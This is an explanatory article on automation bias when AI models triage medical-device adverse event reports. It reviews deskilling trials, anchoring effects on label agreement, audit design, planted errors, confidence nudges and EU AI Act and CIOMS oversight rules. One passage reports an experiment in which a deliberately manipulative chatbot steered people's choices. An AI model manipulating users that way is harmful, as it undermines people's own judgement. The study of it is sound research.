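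A heavier workload could also explain the apparent loss of skill. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Not counting excluded procedures, the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that busier doctors may have been more tired or had less time. Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits instead.

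The patients differed too. Those in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The adjustment only distinguished patients under 60 from older ones, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find.

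Some of the drop may also be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The clinic with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, 12.1 percentage points. The doctors also did not clearly miss more of the most dangerous growths. They found about as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before, and they found cancer in eight patients, compared with six before, although these numbers are too small to be reassuring.

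### Lost skill or redirected attention

The journal published several replies in December 2025. In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and give their attention to other parts. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if the institution doesn't preserve the abilities people need when the tool is absent or wrong.

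A device reviewer who spends less time on routine reports could become better at investigating complex failures. But the model's misses are among the reports it labels routine, so finding them requires skill at reading routine reports, which the reviewer now practices less.

In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov worried that trainees would learn to look for the AI's markings instead of growths. Budzyń and two co-authors agreed that trainees should be studied. They called their work hypothesis-generating and said rigorous trials were needed to determine whether the effect was real.

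### Studies from Norway and Japan

A Norwegian trial followed in June 2026. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

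| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last phases, so there was no clear sign of lasting gain or loss. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Deskilling might therefore disappear once people work without the tool. If so, it could still persist among reviewers of a report queue where the model is always on.

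The trial can't rule out a moderate loss. Among the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. These doctors also did not measurably improve with the tool, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The inexperienced doctors had an average of 17 more months of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss. Three of the seven performed only 14 to 25 colonoscopies in the last phase.

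*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at one Japanese centre for three years. Half of the examination rooms had AI, so the doctors kept working both with and without it, as in Poland. In 4,712 colonoscopies, half of them with AI, the researchers found no decline in unaided detection. Doctors who had started with high detection rates continued to improve without AI, and the others showed no significant change.

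However, the researchers matched patients on known characteristics instead of assigning them at random. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) noticed that doctors found significantly more invasive cancers without AI, and they suggest that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's team reports 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it. The team considers unmeasured differences between the patients a likelier explanation, because the cancers were large and AI mainly helps with small growths. If such differences could nearly double the number of cancers in one group, they could also have hidden some loss of skill.

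Together, the three studies make a rapid and permanent loss of skill look unlikely, but they do not rule out a smaller or temporary one. Sánchez found only the Polish study and classed it as a "signal" that needs confirmation, and the other two give more reason for caution.

The colonoscopy findings apply only loosely to report review. Searching a moving image is a different skill from reading a narrative and knowing what is normal for an infusion pump. Report reviewers also need their unaided skill every time the model mislabels a report, whereas colonoscopists need theirs when the tool is off. An office that wants to know whether its reviewers are losing skill should measure their unaided accuracy before it introduces the model, because it can't reconstruct that baseline later.

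### Why lost capacity returns slowly

A reviewer who is only out of practice might recover quickly, if the Norwegian result applies here. Replacing one who has left takes much longer. Sean Boyd, who used to run the CDRH office responsible for adverse event reporting, told MedTech Dive that training a new device reviewer takes an estimated two to three years.

On that estimate, someone hired in October 2026 would be fully trained between October 2028 and October 2029. If the number of device records kept growing by 13% a year, it would be 28% to 44% higher by then. Boyd was speaking about device reviewers in general, and learning to read reports well may take less time than learning the whole job.

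Training also depends on the people who remain. Boyd said that the center's institutional memory was "severely diminished", and a current reviewer told MedTech Dive that in several divisions all the team leads had left for industry. An experienced analyst might remember that a manufacturer described an earlier pump failure as a "display issue" before it turned out to be serious. A newcomer with a good search tool could find the old reports, but only after suspecting a connection.

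If newcomers learn mainly from reports that already carry a model's label, they may learn to reproduce its judgements, including the wrong ones. This is an inference from the experiments on anchoring, and nobody appears to have compared reviewers trained with and without model labels.

### When accepted labels become the answer key

Suppose a model assigns one code to each of 1,000 pump reports and gets 100 wrong. Reviewers see its codes, correct 30 of the errors and accept everything else. In the record, the other 70 errors look like agreement between the reviewers and the model. The agreement rate is 97%, although the model was right only 90% of the time.

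| Errors corrected, out of 100 | Human-model agreement | Correct codes in the final record |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 100% |
| 30 | 97% | 93% |
| 0 | 100% | 90% |

If a is the model's accuracy and c is the share of its errors that reviewers correct,

agreement = 1 − (1 − a) × c.

Agreement between reviewers and the model rises when the model makes fewer errors or when reviewers catch fewer of them, and the agreement rate alone doesn't show which has happened. Agreement would be 97% if the model were right 97% of the time and reviewers corrected every error, but it could also be 97% if the model made more errors and reviewers missed some of them. Cohen's kappa doesn't solve this problem, because it doesn't account for reviewers having seen the model's answer.

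The problem gets worse when the office tests a replacement model against the final record. A perfect new model would match the record on only 930 reports, because the record still contains 70 wrong codes. The old model would match it on 970. The office would conclude that the perfect model was worse and might reject it.

The formula assumes that reviewers never change a correct code. If they wrongly changed 20, agreement would fall to 95% even though the model was just as accurate, so low agreement does not prove that a model is bad either.

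### How much shared labels can inflate a score

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* shows how large the distortion can be. GPT-4's labels for quotations had an F1 score of 0.47 when compared with the majority view of five people who had worked without suggestions. The same labels scored 0.79 when compared with the majority view of five people who had seen them. The unassisted group applied one label, for people who based vaccine decisions on data, to four quotations, while a group that saw suggestions applied it to 19.

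Some of the increase could be real improvement, since a good suggestion can point out something a person overlooked. The task was also subjective, the participants were online workers, and the unassisted majority was not necessarily right. But an office that had only the assisted labels could not tell improvement from anchoring.

A second model may not be an independent check. Llama's labels had an F1 of 0.62 when scored against GPT-4's, but only 0.44 against those of the unassisted people. Two models can share errors, so their agreement may make both look more accurate than they are.

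Specialists can be influenced as well. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four policy experts assigned topics to paragraphs of interviews. On average, they assigned 44% of the topics GPT-4 chose for the same paragraphs when they worked alone, and 71% when they could see its choices. They also worked more than twice as fast when they could see the choices, which is a benefit. With only four experts, the size of these effects is uncertain.

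In an earlier stage, two of the experts drew up a list of topics with GPT-4's suggestions, and two others did so without them. The pair with suggestions mostly merged or removed the model's topics and rarely added new ones. All four then agreed on a final list of 20 topics, including five that GPT-4 had missed. In device reports, the equivalent worry would be a new kind of failure for which the model suggests no suitable code.

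*Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) reports that students corrected many wrong suggestions, including some that were easy for a person to judge but hard for a model misled by particular words. Beck and colleagues' annotators caught obvious errors far more often than errors of definition. Reviewers may therefore remove the easy mistakes from a device database and leave the subtle ones, such as a motor failure coded as a user error.

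### Retraining on the model's own mistakes

If the 100 miscoded reports all described the same fault, a model retrained on them would get 70 examples with the wrong code and 30 with the right one, and would probably keep choosing the wrong code. A priority score would be less affected. If reviewers had marked 30 of 100 similar reports as urgent, a well-calibrated model could learn that such reports have a 30% chance of being urgent, far above the average of one in 21 in the flagged pile. A few corrections can therefore fix a triage model if it has enough examples to learn the pattern. But if the office closes unflagged reports unread, there are no corrections, and every urgent report the model misses is labelled routine in the training data.

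In *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), an image classifier repeatedly learned from data that it had partly labelled itself. With four model-made labels for every human one, its bias towards the label "dog" grew by 0.8% over 90 rounds, while its overall accuracy improved by 1.6% because it had more data. The increase in bias was small, but anyone who tracked only overall accuracy would have missed it.

The model's scores can also change the outcomes from which its successor learns. Liley, Emerson and colleagues analysed this problem for risk scores that prompt people to intervene, in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020). If a score correctly identifies a patient as high-risk and treatment prevents the harm, a new model trained on that good outcome may rate similar patients as low-risk. Liley and colleagues show that performance can worsen even when the fitting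 method improves.

In a report queue, the bias could be in the opposite direction. A report labelled routine gets no follow-up, so the manufacturer sends no further details, and the file contains nothing to suggest the label was wrong. A model trained to predict which reports lead to follow-up would then learn to repeat the earlier model's choices. To correct this, the office would need reviewers to judge some reports without seeing the label, including some that would have gone unread under the model's triage.

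## Audits and working methods that keep human review independent

A random audit is the most direct way to get independent judgements. The office draws a random sample of the reports the model did not flag, and reviewers read them without seeing the model's label. Other methods are meant to keep reviewers alert while they work with the labels.

### How many reports an audit needs

In the million-report example, one unflagged report in 3,600 is urgent. If p is the share of urgent reports and n is the number of reports in the audit, the chance of finding at least one urgent report is

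1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

An audit needs a random sample of about 10,800 reports to have a 95% chance of including at least one case that occurs once in 3,600 reports (n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 1/3,600)). For rare events, 3 ÷ p gives nearly the same answer, where p is the proportion of reports that are such cases. At five minutes per report, the audit takes 900 hours, or half a year's work for one person. This adds about 11% to the time needed to read the flagged reports.

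The sample size depends on how rare urgent reports are and very little on how many reports there are to sample from, so an office with three million reports could also sample 10,800. But if it wanted the same assurance for each of 20 device groups, it would need 20 audits, which would take 18,000 hours.

An audit of this size gives only a rough estimate. On average it would find three urgent reports. If it found three, the best estimate would be 250 misses in the whole pile, with a 95% confidence interval of about 50 to 730. The model's sensitivity could be anywhere from 87% to 99%. To estimate the number of misses to within 50%, the office would have to read about 52,000 reports, which would take 4,300 hours. The smaller audit can show that a model has become much worse, but it can't distinguish a sensitivity of 95% from one of 97%.

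Auditors will also raise false alarms. If they call 5% of routine reports urgent, the rate assumed earlier for unaided reviewers, they will flag about 540 routine reports along with the three urgent ones. An office that counted all of them as urgent would conclude that the model had missed some 45,000 urgent reports. Senior reviewers therefore have to judge the flagged reports again, which would take another 270 hours at half an hour each.

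### Why auditors must not see the label

Automation bias can distort the audit meant to detect the model's errors. If auditors can see the "routine" labels and therefore miss half of the urgent reports, as reviewers did in the earlier example, the office would estimate 125 misses instead of 250 and put the model's sensitivity at 97.4% instead of 95%. Auditors would also need to review 21,600 reports for a 95% chance of finding one urgent report.

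Even with the label hidden, auditors can tell that a report was unflagged if they know the whole sample came from the unflagged pile. The office can solve this by drawing 12,000 reports from the whole queue. The sample would include about 1,200 flagged reports and 60 urgent ones, the same share of urgent reports (one in 200) as in the queue. This takes only 100 more hours, and auditors who sometimes find an urgent report are less likely to stop looking.

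The office can also use the flagged reports to check the auditors. If auditors miss 10% of the urgent reports that other reviewers recognised, they probably miss at least that share of the urgent reports among the unflagged ones, and the office should raise its estimate of how many urgent reports went unflagged. Auditors should not see the model's summary, its suggested codes or the previous reviewer's decision, because each can reveal whether the model flagged the report.

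### Looking harder where misses are likely

An office can find more misses in the same time by oversampling reports that the model is likely to misjudge. These include reports on new devices, those with rare codes, and those with words that suggest death or injury. Lalani and colleagues similarly searched for phrases such as "patient died".

If 45,000 of the 900,000 unflagged reports meet one of these criteria, and those 45,000 include 150 of the 250 urgent ones, then one in 300 of them is urgent. The office would have to read only about 900 of them for a 95% chance of finding at least one urgent report. That would take 75 hours, compared with 900 hours if it sampled from all the unflagged reports.

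Such targeting can miss a fault that looks ordinary. In one version of the example, 200 of the 250 misses concern a faulty software update to an established pump, and the reports describe the problem mildly under a common code. None of these 200 would meet the criteria, so an audit limited to the targeted group would miss the fault no matter how many reports the auditors read.

A sensible compromise is to divide the 10,800 reports equally between the targeted group and the rest. The results need weighting, because an urgent report found in the larger group represents many more unread ones:

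estimated misses = (45,000 ÷ 5,400) × targeted finds + (855,000 ÷ 5,400) × other finds.

Each targeted find therefore counts for about eight misses, and each other find for about 158.

| Audit | Urgent reports found, on average | Standard error of the estimate of 250 misses | Chance of finding the pump fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,800 at random | 3 | 144 | 91% |
| 5,400 targeted, 5,400 from the rest | 19 | 131 | 72% |
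| 900 targeted only | 3 | No estimate for the whole pile | 0% |

The last column uses the version with 200 pump reports, and the others use the version with 150 misses in the targeted group. The divided audit finds six times as many urgent reports as the random one, so it gives the office more errors to learn from. But it barely improves the estimate of the total, because most of the uncertainty comes from the large group, where it rarely finds urgent reports. It is also more likely to miss the pump fault.

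### Judging before the label appears

Reviewers can record their own judgement of every report before they see the model's. This is a form of *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think before they accept an answer.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared ways of presenting AI suggestions to 199 online participants. Each participant saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient that had the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own decision first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

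| Share of answers | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance, but people without AI still did much better on the meals the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy was about the same with and without forcing. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that forcing also made people follow correct suggestions less often. The three forcing methods did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than the other two. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and those who enjoy mental effort benefited more from them.

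Newer work with clinicians is less favourable to deciding first. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 70 US physicians to consult a customised version of GPT-4 either from the start or after writing down their own answers. Physicians scored 85% when the AI came first and 82% when it came second, which was not a significant difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher than the AI-second group. Both groups did better overall than physicians using conventional resources, who scored 75%.

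However, Everett and colleagues' trial had no planted errors, and GPT-4 alone scored at least as well as the physicians who used it. Under those conditions, following the AI more closely usually helps. A report queue may be similar on average, but a safeguard against automation bias has to work on the few reports where the model is wrong, and the trial provides little evidence about such cases.

Reviewers who form their own judgment first can still abandon it after seeing an AI's advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with AI. The experts abandoned a correct first estimate for wrong AI advice at a rate of about 7%. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents sometimes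 changed their reading of a mammogram because the AI pointed out something they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted it more than their own judgment.

Having reviewers decide before they see the model's label could still help considerably in the example. Reviewers who judged the 250 mislabelled urgent reports alone would recognise 225 as urgent. If they changed their minds about one in ten of those after seeing the "routine" label (an invented figure), they would still catch about 200, compared with 125 if they had seen the label first. The office could catch more by sending disagreements to a second person instead of letting the first reviewer back down. Either way, it should keep the first judgement on record, because testing the next model requires independent answers.

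The reviewer's first judgement should include a "not enough information" option. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which people who received AI advice were less willing to admit that they didn't know. Paying them for accuracy made them override the advice more often, but did not restore that willingness to its level without AI. A reviewer who sees that the model has confidently labelled an infusion pump report "routine" might similarly fail to ask the manufacturer for the pump's event log.

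The main drawback of having reviewers record a judgement before they see the model's answer is that they can no longer save time by skimming reports labelled routine. Some may also enter "routine" after a glance just to reveal the model's answer, without properly reviewing the report. An office could require independent judgements only on a random tenth of reports and on doubtful cases, which would take less time and still provide data for checking the model.

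### Planted test reports

An office can test whether reviewers question the labels by planting reports with labels it knows to be wrong. It might take an old report of a pump failure that turned out to be urgent, change the identifying details, label it "routine" and put it in the queue. The override rate is the share of planted errors that reviewers overrule.

There is little evidence on how well planting errors works as a routine practice. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends training clinicians in simulations with intentionally wrong AI advice, but doesn't test whether this helps them notice errors. The clinical experiments described earlier do show that planted errors can be used to measure deference.

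In the example, reading all million reports at five minutes each would take about 46 reviewers. If each received 20 planted errors a year, the office would get 920 results from about 77 hours of reading, plus the time to prepare the errors. If reviewers overruled half of them, the confidence interval for the office's overrule rate would be roughly 47% to 53%. For one reviewer who caught 10 out of 20, it would be about 30% to 70%, far too wide to judge that person's performance.

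The planted errors would also make wrong "routine" labels nearly five times as common as usual, which may make reviewers more careful. That is good for patients but could inflate the override rate. If a few reviewers learn to recognise the planted reports, the rate will rise without any benefit.

The difficulty of the tests also matters, since Beck and colleagues' annotators caught obvious errors much more often than subtle ones. An office could produce almost any override rate by its choice of errors, so it should keep the mix constant from year to year. It should also include reports that sound alarming but are routine, so that reviewers can't get a perfect score by overruling every label.

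Even a good set of test reports covers only faults that somebody has already recognised, so it can't directly measure how reviewers would respond to a new one. The office also has to keep these planted reports out of the real database, where they would add events that never happened.

### Explanations and highlighted evidence

An explanation could help a reviewer notice a mistake, or make a wrong label more convincing. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three formats or no AI at all.

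Radiologists who saw an AI's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. A list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, did not significantly improve accuracy over working without AI.

| When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong | Radiologists who followed it |
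|---|---|
| Little or no explanation | 30.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 30.4% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 80.0% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians recognise and correct the model's errors. The table supports this only in comparison with the list. Radiologists accepted wrong advice just as often with the reasoning as with almost no explanation, although GPT-4 was wrong on somewhat different cases in each format. Some of the advantage probably came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 75% with the short answer. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for these differences, but it was not significant when they used only cases on which all formats were equally right or wrong.

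The result for the list points to a risk in coding tools. A reviewer shown five suggested problem codes may choose the best of them without considering that the right one is missing. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list can seem complete and so discourage people from thinking of alternatives.

Other evidence also gives little reason to rely on explanations alone. Liu and colleagues report that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. They add that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. *Who Does What*, a review of the roles people assign to language models, cites research in which explanations led users to overestimate a model's accuracy.

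A more promising approach is to point reviewers to evidence without giving them a verdict. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* tested this with 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts, who decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health crisis. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the same AI only flagged a feature of the situation, their decisions were as unbiased as those made without AI.

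For the pump report, the system could highlight the sentence about the missing pulse instead of showing "urgent" or "routine". The reviewer could check the highlight quickly, and software could confirm that the sentence is in the report. But if the model highlights a battery problem instead, the reviewer may stop there and miss the pulse. Reducing the influence of wrong flags may also reduce the influence of correct ones.

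One remedy is to have the tool answer a few fixed questions, such as whether the patient died or needed treatment, and quote a sentence from the report to support each answer. If it finds no such sentence, it should display "no statement found" rather than "no harm", so the reviewer knows to check the report for that information.

### Confidence displays and the nudge trial

Showing the model's confidence is meant to direct reviewers' effort to doubtful labels. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, adding a confidence percentage to uncertain suggestions made no significant difference. A more elaborate display did better in a 2026 trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

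The trial randomly assigned 72 physicians with training in AI to two groups. All of them assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw a nudge with two parts:

- A notice at the top gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes.
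- A number and a coloured light showed how reliable the recommendation for that case seemed to be, based on the average confidence of three language models.

According to the trial's registration, the light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green at 100%. The three models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in.

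The group with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, P = 0.016). If this is an average over all six cases and the nudge helped only on the three with errors, the gain on those three was about 15 points. The result is the best direct evidence that a change to the screen can make professionals less likely to accept a language model's mistakes. But the interval is wide, so the true benefit could be small.

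The trial tested both parts of the nudge together, so it can't show which one helped. It also had no group without AI, which would have shown whether the nudge removed all or only part of the harm from wrong advice. Half of the recommendations were wrong, a far higher share than in a report queue, and a physician who sees a red light in a supervised 75-minute session may pay more attention to it than one who has already seen thousands of them.

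The planted errors may also have been unusually easy for the three models to detect. The researchers had inserted them, so even GPT-5.1 was not rating its own natural mistakes. If all three models misunderstand a new pump fault in the same way, the light could be green for a report that needs attention.

The accuracy notice would need changing for device reports. Telling reviewers that 99.97% of "routine" labels are right would be accurate, but it would encourage them to skim. It would be better to tell them that the model misses one urgent report in 20 and to name the devices on which it does worst. The office also needs to test the confidence score behind the light on its own reports, because some models' stated confidence was a poor guide to their errors in MADE.

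Studies in other settings offer some support for timely warnings. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that warnings reduced people's tendency to adopt an AI's bias in a medical setting. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested 150 people, some of whom received warnings while talking with a manipulative chatbot. A brief, well-timed warning reduced the share of the chatbot's recommendations that people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to the warning, the share was 63.0%, which was not significantly different from the share without a warning.

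That experiment was very different from report review, and each group had only about 30 people. Still, it is a reason to try a simple warning before asking reviewers to justify every decision. Reviewers would soon stop noticing a warning that appeared on every report, so the office should save it for cases where it has evidence that the model is weak.

### A second model as checker

A second model can process every unflagged report, which no audit could do at a similar cost. The office then has people read the reports on which the two models disagree.

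If the second model also had a sensitivity of 95% and its errors were unrelated to the first model's, it would flag all but about 12 of the 250 missed reports. But models can share errors. If both classified the faulty pump software as a display problem, the second model would find none of the reports about the pump and at most 50 of the 250.

A checker should receive only the original report, without the first model's label or a person's decision, because telling a model to be independent is evidently a weak safeguard. In Everett and colleagues' trial, GPT-4 had instructions to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers. When it received those answers along with the case, its own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it did not.

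People who settle disagreements can't correct an error that everyone shares. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* recommends judging an AI that reads eye photographs by how well its errors complement those of the human readers. For device reports, the best model to check the first one may therefore be slightly less accurate overall but better at the cases the first one misses. The random audit should still include reports on which both models agree.

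If the second model flagged 2% of the unflagged reports, people would have to read another 18,000 reports to resolve the disagreements, which would take 1,500 hours. That would be worth the time if it found many of the 250. The office can find out by running a trial on old reports that have independent human judgements.

### Protected reading time

None of these methods works if reviewers have to rush. Rosbach and colleagues had pathologists assess half of the images under time pressure. Wrong advice did not overturn correct estimates more often under pressure, but the resulting errors were larger, and the pathologists relied more on the AI. The AI also offset some of the accuracy lost to time pressure. Hurried reviewers may therefore benefit most from a good model but be least able to limit the effects of its mistakes.

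The study was small and concerned estimates from images. Beck and colleagues found almost no link between time and accuracy in their annotation task. More time probably helps only when reviewers use it to look for evidence. A five-minute minimum on screen for each report would waste time on simple reports and be too short for some others, since a 1,500-word entry takes about six minutes just to read.

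Reserving hours for reading would be better than setting a timer for each report. For example, the office could set aside 900 hours a year for the random audit and forbid managers from moving those hours to work with deadlines. It could also give reviewers more time for long narratives and for reports with event logs. Other work would then take longer, or the office would need more staff. The protection fails if managers still reward people for the number of reports they close.

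### Measures an organisation could publish

Three measures would let outsiders see whether human review still works. The table shows what the example office might publish if its reviewers read every report.

| Measure | Example |
|---|---|
| Misses in the unflagged pile | 3 urgent reports in an audit of 10,800, or about 250 in the whole pile (95% interval 50 to 730) |
| Override rate on planted errors | 460 of 920 wrong "routine" labels overruled (50%) |
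| Minutes per report | 20 for flagged reports and 3.3 for the rest, or 5 on average |

An audit can use the number of misses to measure the model and the override rate to measure its reviewers. If the estimated misses stayed at 250 while the override rate fell from 50% to 20%, reviewers would be catching fewer of the model's errors, even though the model was no worse.

The audit result should come with the sample size, date and model version, because a model update can make an old result irrelevant. The override rate should appear next to the share of correct labels that reviewers overruled. Ideally, someone outside the triage team would choose the audit sample and the planted errors, since the team has an interest in a good score.

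Minutes per report is the easiest measure to collect and to misread. A report can sit open on a screen while the reviewer answers email. The average must also count unopened reports as zero minutes. If the office closed all 900,000 unflagged reports unread and spent 20 minutes on each of the other 100,000, it could claim an average of 20 minutes per reviewed report, although the average across all reports would be only two.

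## What rules require of human oversight

An office that published these three measures would do more than most rules on human oversight require. Some rules cover only medicines, some bind only government agencies, and the best-known one does not apply yet. Many require a person to be present and able to overrule the machine, but few require evidence that the person catches its errors, which is what matters if reviewers tend to accept wrong labels.

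### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. The relevant passage is in Article 14, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives as amended to July 2026. The article covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The company that develops such a system, the *provider*, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The organisation that uses it is the *deployer*. The provider must supply the system in a form that enables the deployer's overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

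- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of the risk of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or override the output in any particular case
- stop the system.

Everything on this list concerns what people are able to do, so a provider could arguably meet the requirement on automation bias with a training slide or an on-screen notice. But in Skitka's flight simulations, neither training about automation bias nor a reminder to verify led to significantly fewer omission errors. Awareness of the bias is therefore likely to be a weak safeguard against a wrong "routine" label.

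The word "effectively" in Article 14 could support a stricter reading. A court might decide that reviewers who overlook half of a model's mistakes are not overseeing it effectively. But the article sets no error rate, test or minimum reading time for judging this.

The article's strictest provision applies only to remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some law enforcement and border control. This provision requires people to carry out a check, while the rest of the article requires only that they be able to.

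Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act's division of responsibility does not match the causes of automation bias. The provider controls the wording and colour of a label, but the deployer decides how many reports a reviewer must finish in a day. The duty that mentions automation bias by name falls on the provider, who cannot hire more reviewers. Article 26 does require deployers to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them, so an office that left its reviewers 30 seconds per report might break that rule.

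### Whether a triage tool is high-risk

A system can be high-risk in two ways, one of which is to belong to a field listed in the Act's Annex III. Cuatrecasas' law firm summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among these fields. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) adds credit assessment and law enforcement. Sorting device reports does not obviously belong to any of them. The annex mentions systems that triage patients in emergency care, but those affect who gets treatment first, not which report a regulator reads first.

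The other way for an AI system to be high-risk is to be part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device. An infusion pump that uses AI to set the dose could therefore be high-risk. A tool that processes complaints about the pump does not diagnose or treat anyone, so it is probably not a medical device. That could change if the manufacturer built the triage into the pump's software.

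So the Act could regulate how a nurse oversees the pump but not how a reviewer oversees the software that sorts reports of the pump's failures. This interpretation appears to be untested in court. For AI tools in drug safety, CIOMS expects in *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025) that organisations will need to assess each case carefully, with legal advice where appropriate.

Even high-risk systems do not have to comply yet. The main obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending EU regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed them, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Annex III fields and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. As of December 2026, Article 14 therefore does not require any regulator or manufacturer to address automation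 bias in report triage, and it may never require this.

### Guidance written for medicines

The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) develops guidelines on drug safety with regulators, companies and academics. Its Working Group XIV published its final report on AI in December 2025. The report's advice is not binding. It covers medicines, vaccines and combinations of a medicine and a device, such as prefilled injection pens, but not devices sold on their own, such as infusion pumps.

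CIOMS uses three terms for the role of people. With a human *in the loop*, a person can intervene in every decision. With a human *on the loop*, the system works more independently while people monitor it. A human *in command* decides whether and when to use the system. CIOMS wants a risk assessment to justify any process with nobody in or on the loop.

These terms describe where a person stands in the process, not how well the person reviews. In the million-report example, reviewers who read every report and see the model's label are in the loop, yet they miss half of the urgent reports that the model labelled routine. Auditors who read a sample without seeing the labels are on the loop, and they catch far fewer urgent reports but produce better evidence about the model.

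CIOMS is more realistic about reviewers than Article 14. It acknowledges that human review does not guarantee accurate results and that people miss very rare errors more often than frequent ones, so a highly accurate system may need special monitoring. To counter automation bias, it suggests exercises in which staff check simulated false positives. For triage, simulated false negatives would be at least as useful, because wrongly labeling a report "routine" is the more dangerous error.

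If a model that detects serious cases starts to miss some, CIOMS suggests reviewing every case the model classed as non-serious until the problem is understood and fixed. In the example, this would mean reading 900,000 reports, which would take 75,000 hours. An office that had cut its staff to the number needed to read only the flagged reports could not do this.

CIOMS also accepts that an office may reduce human checks as its confidence in the system grows. This is reasonable if the confidence comes from independent judgements, but not if the model only looks better because hurried reviewers miss more of its errors, as in the staffing example. CIOMS asks for indicators chosen in advance and expert review of a sample of outputs. This review would distinguish the two cases if the experts did not see the labels and the sample included unflagged reports.

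CIOMS expects AI to reduce the need for large expert workforces and experts to spend more time on complex cases. It warns that the remaining workforce could be less diverse and less experienced, and compares this to the effects of offshoring. It mainly recommends training and careful management of the change, and acknowledges that organisations may struggle to forecast their staffing needs.

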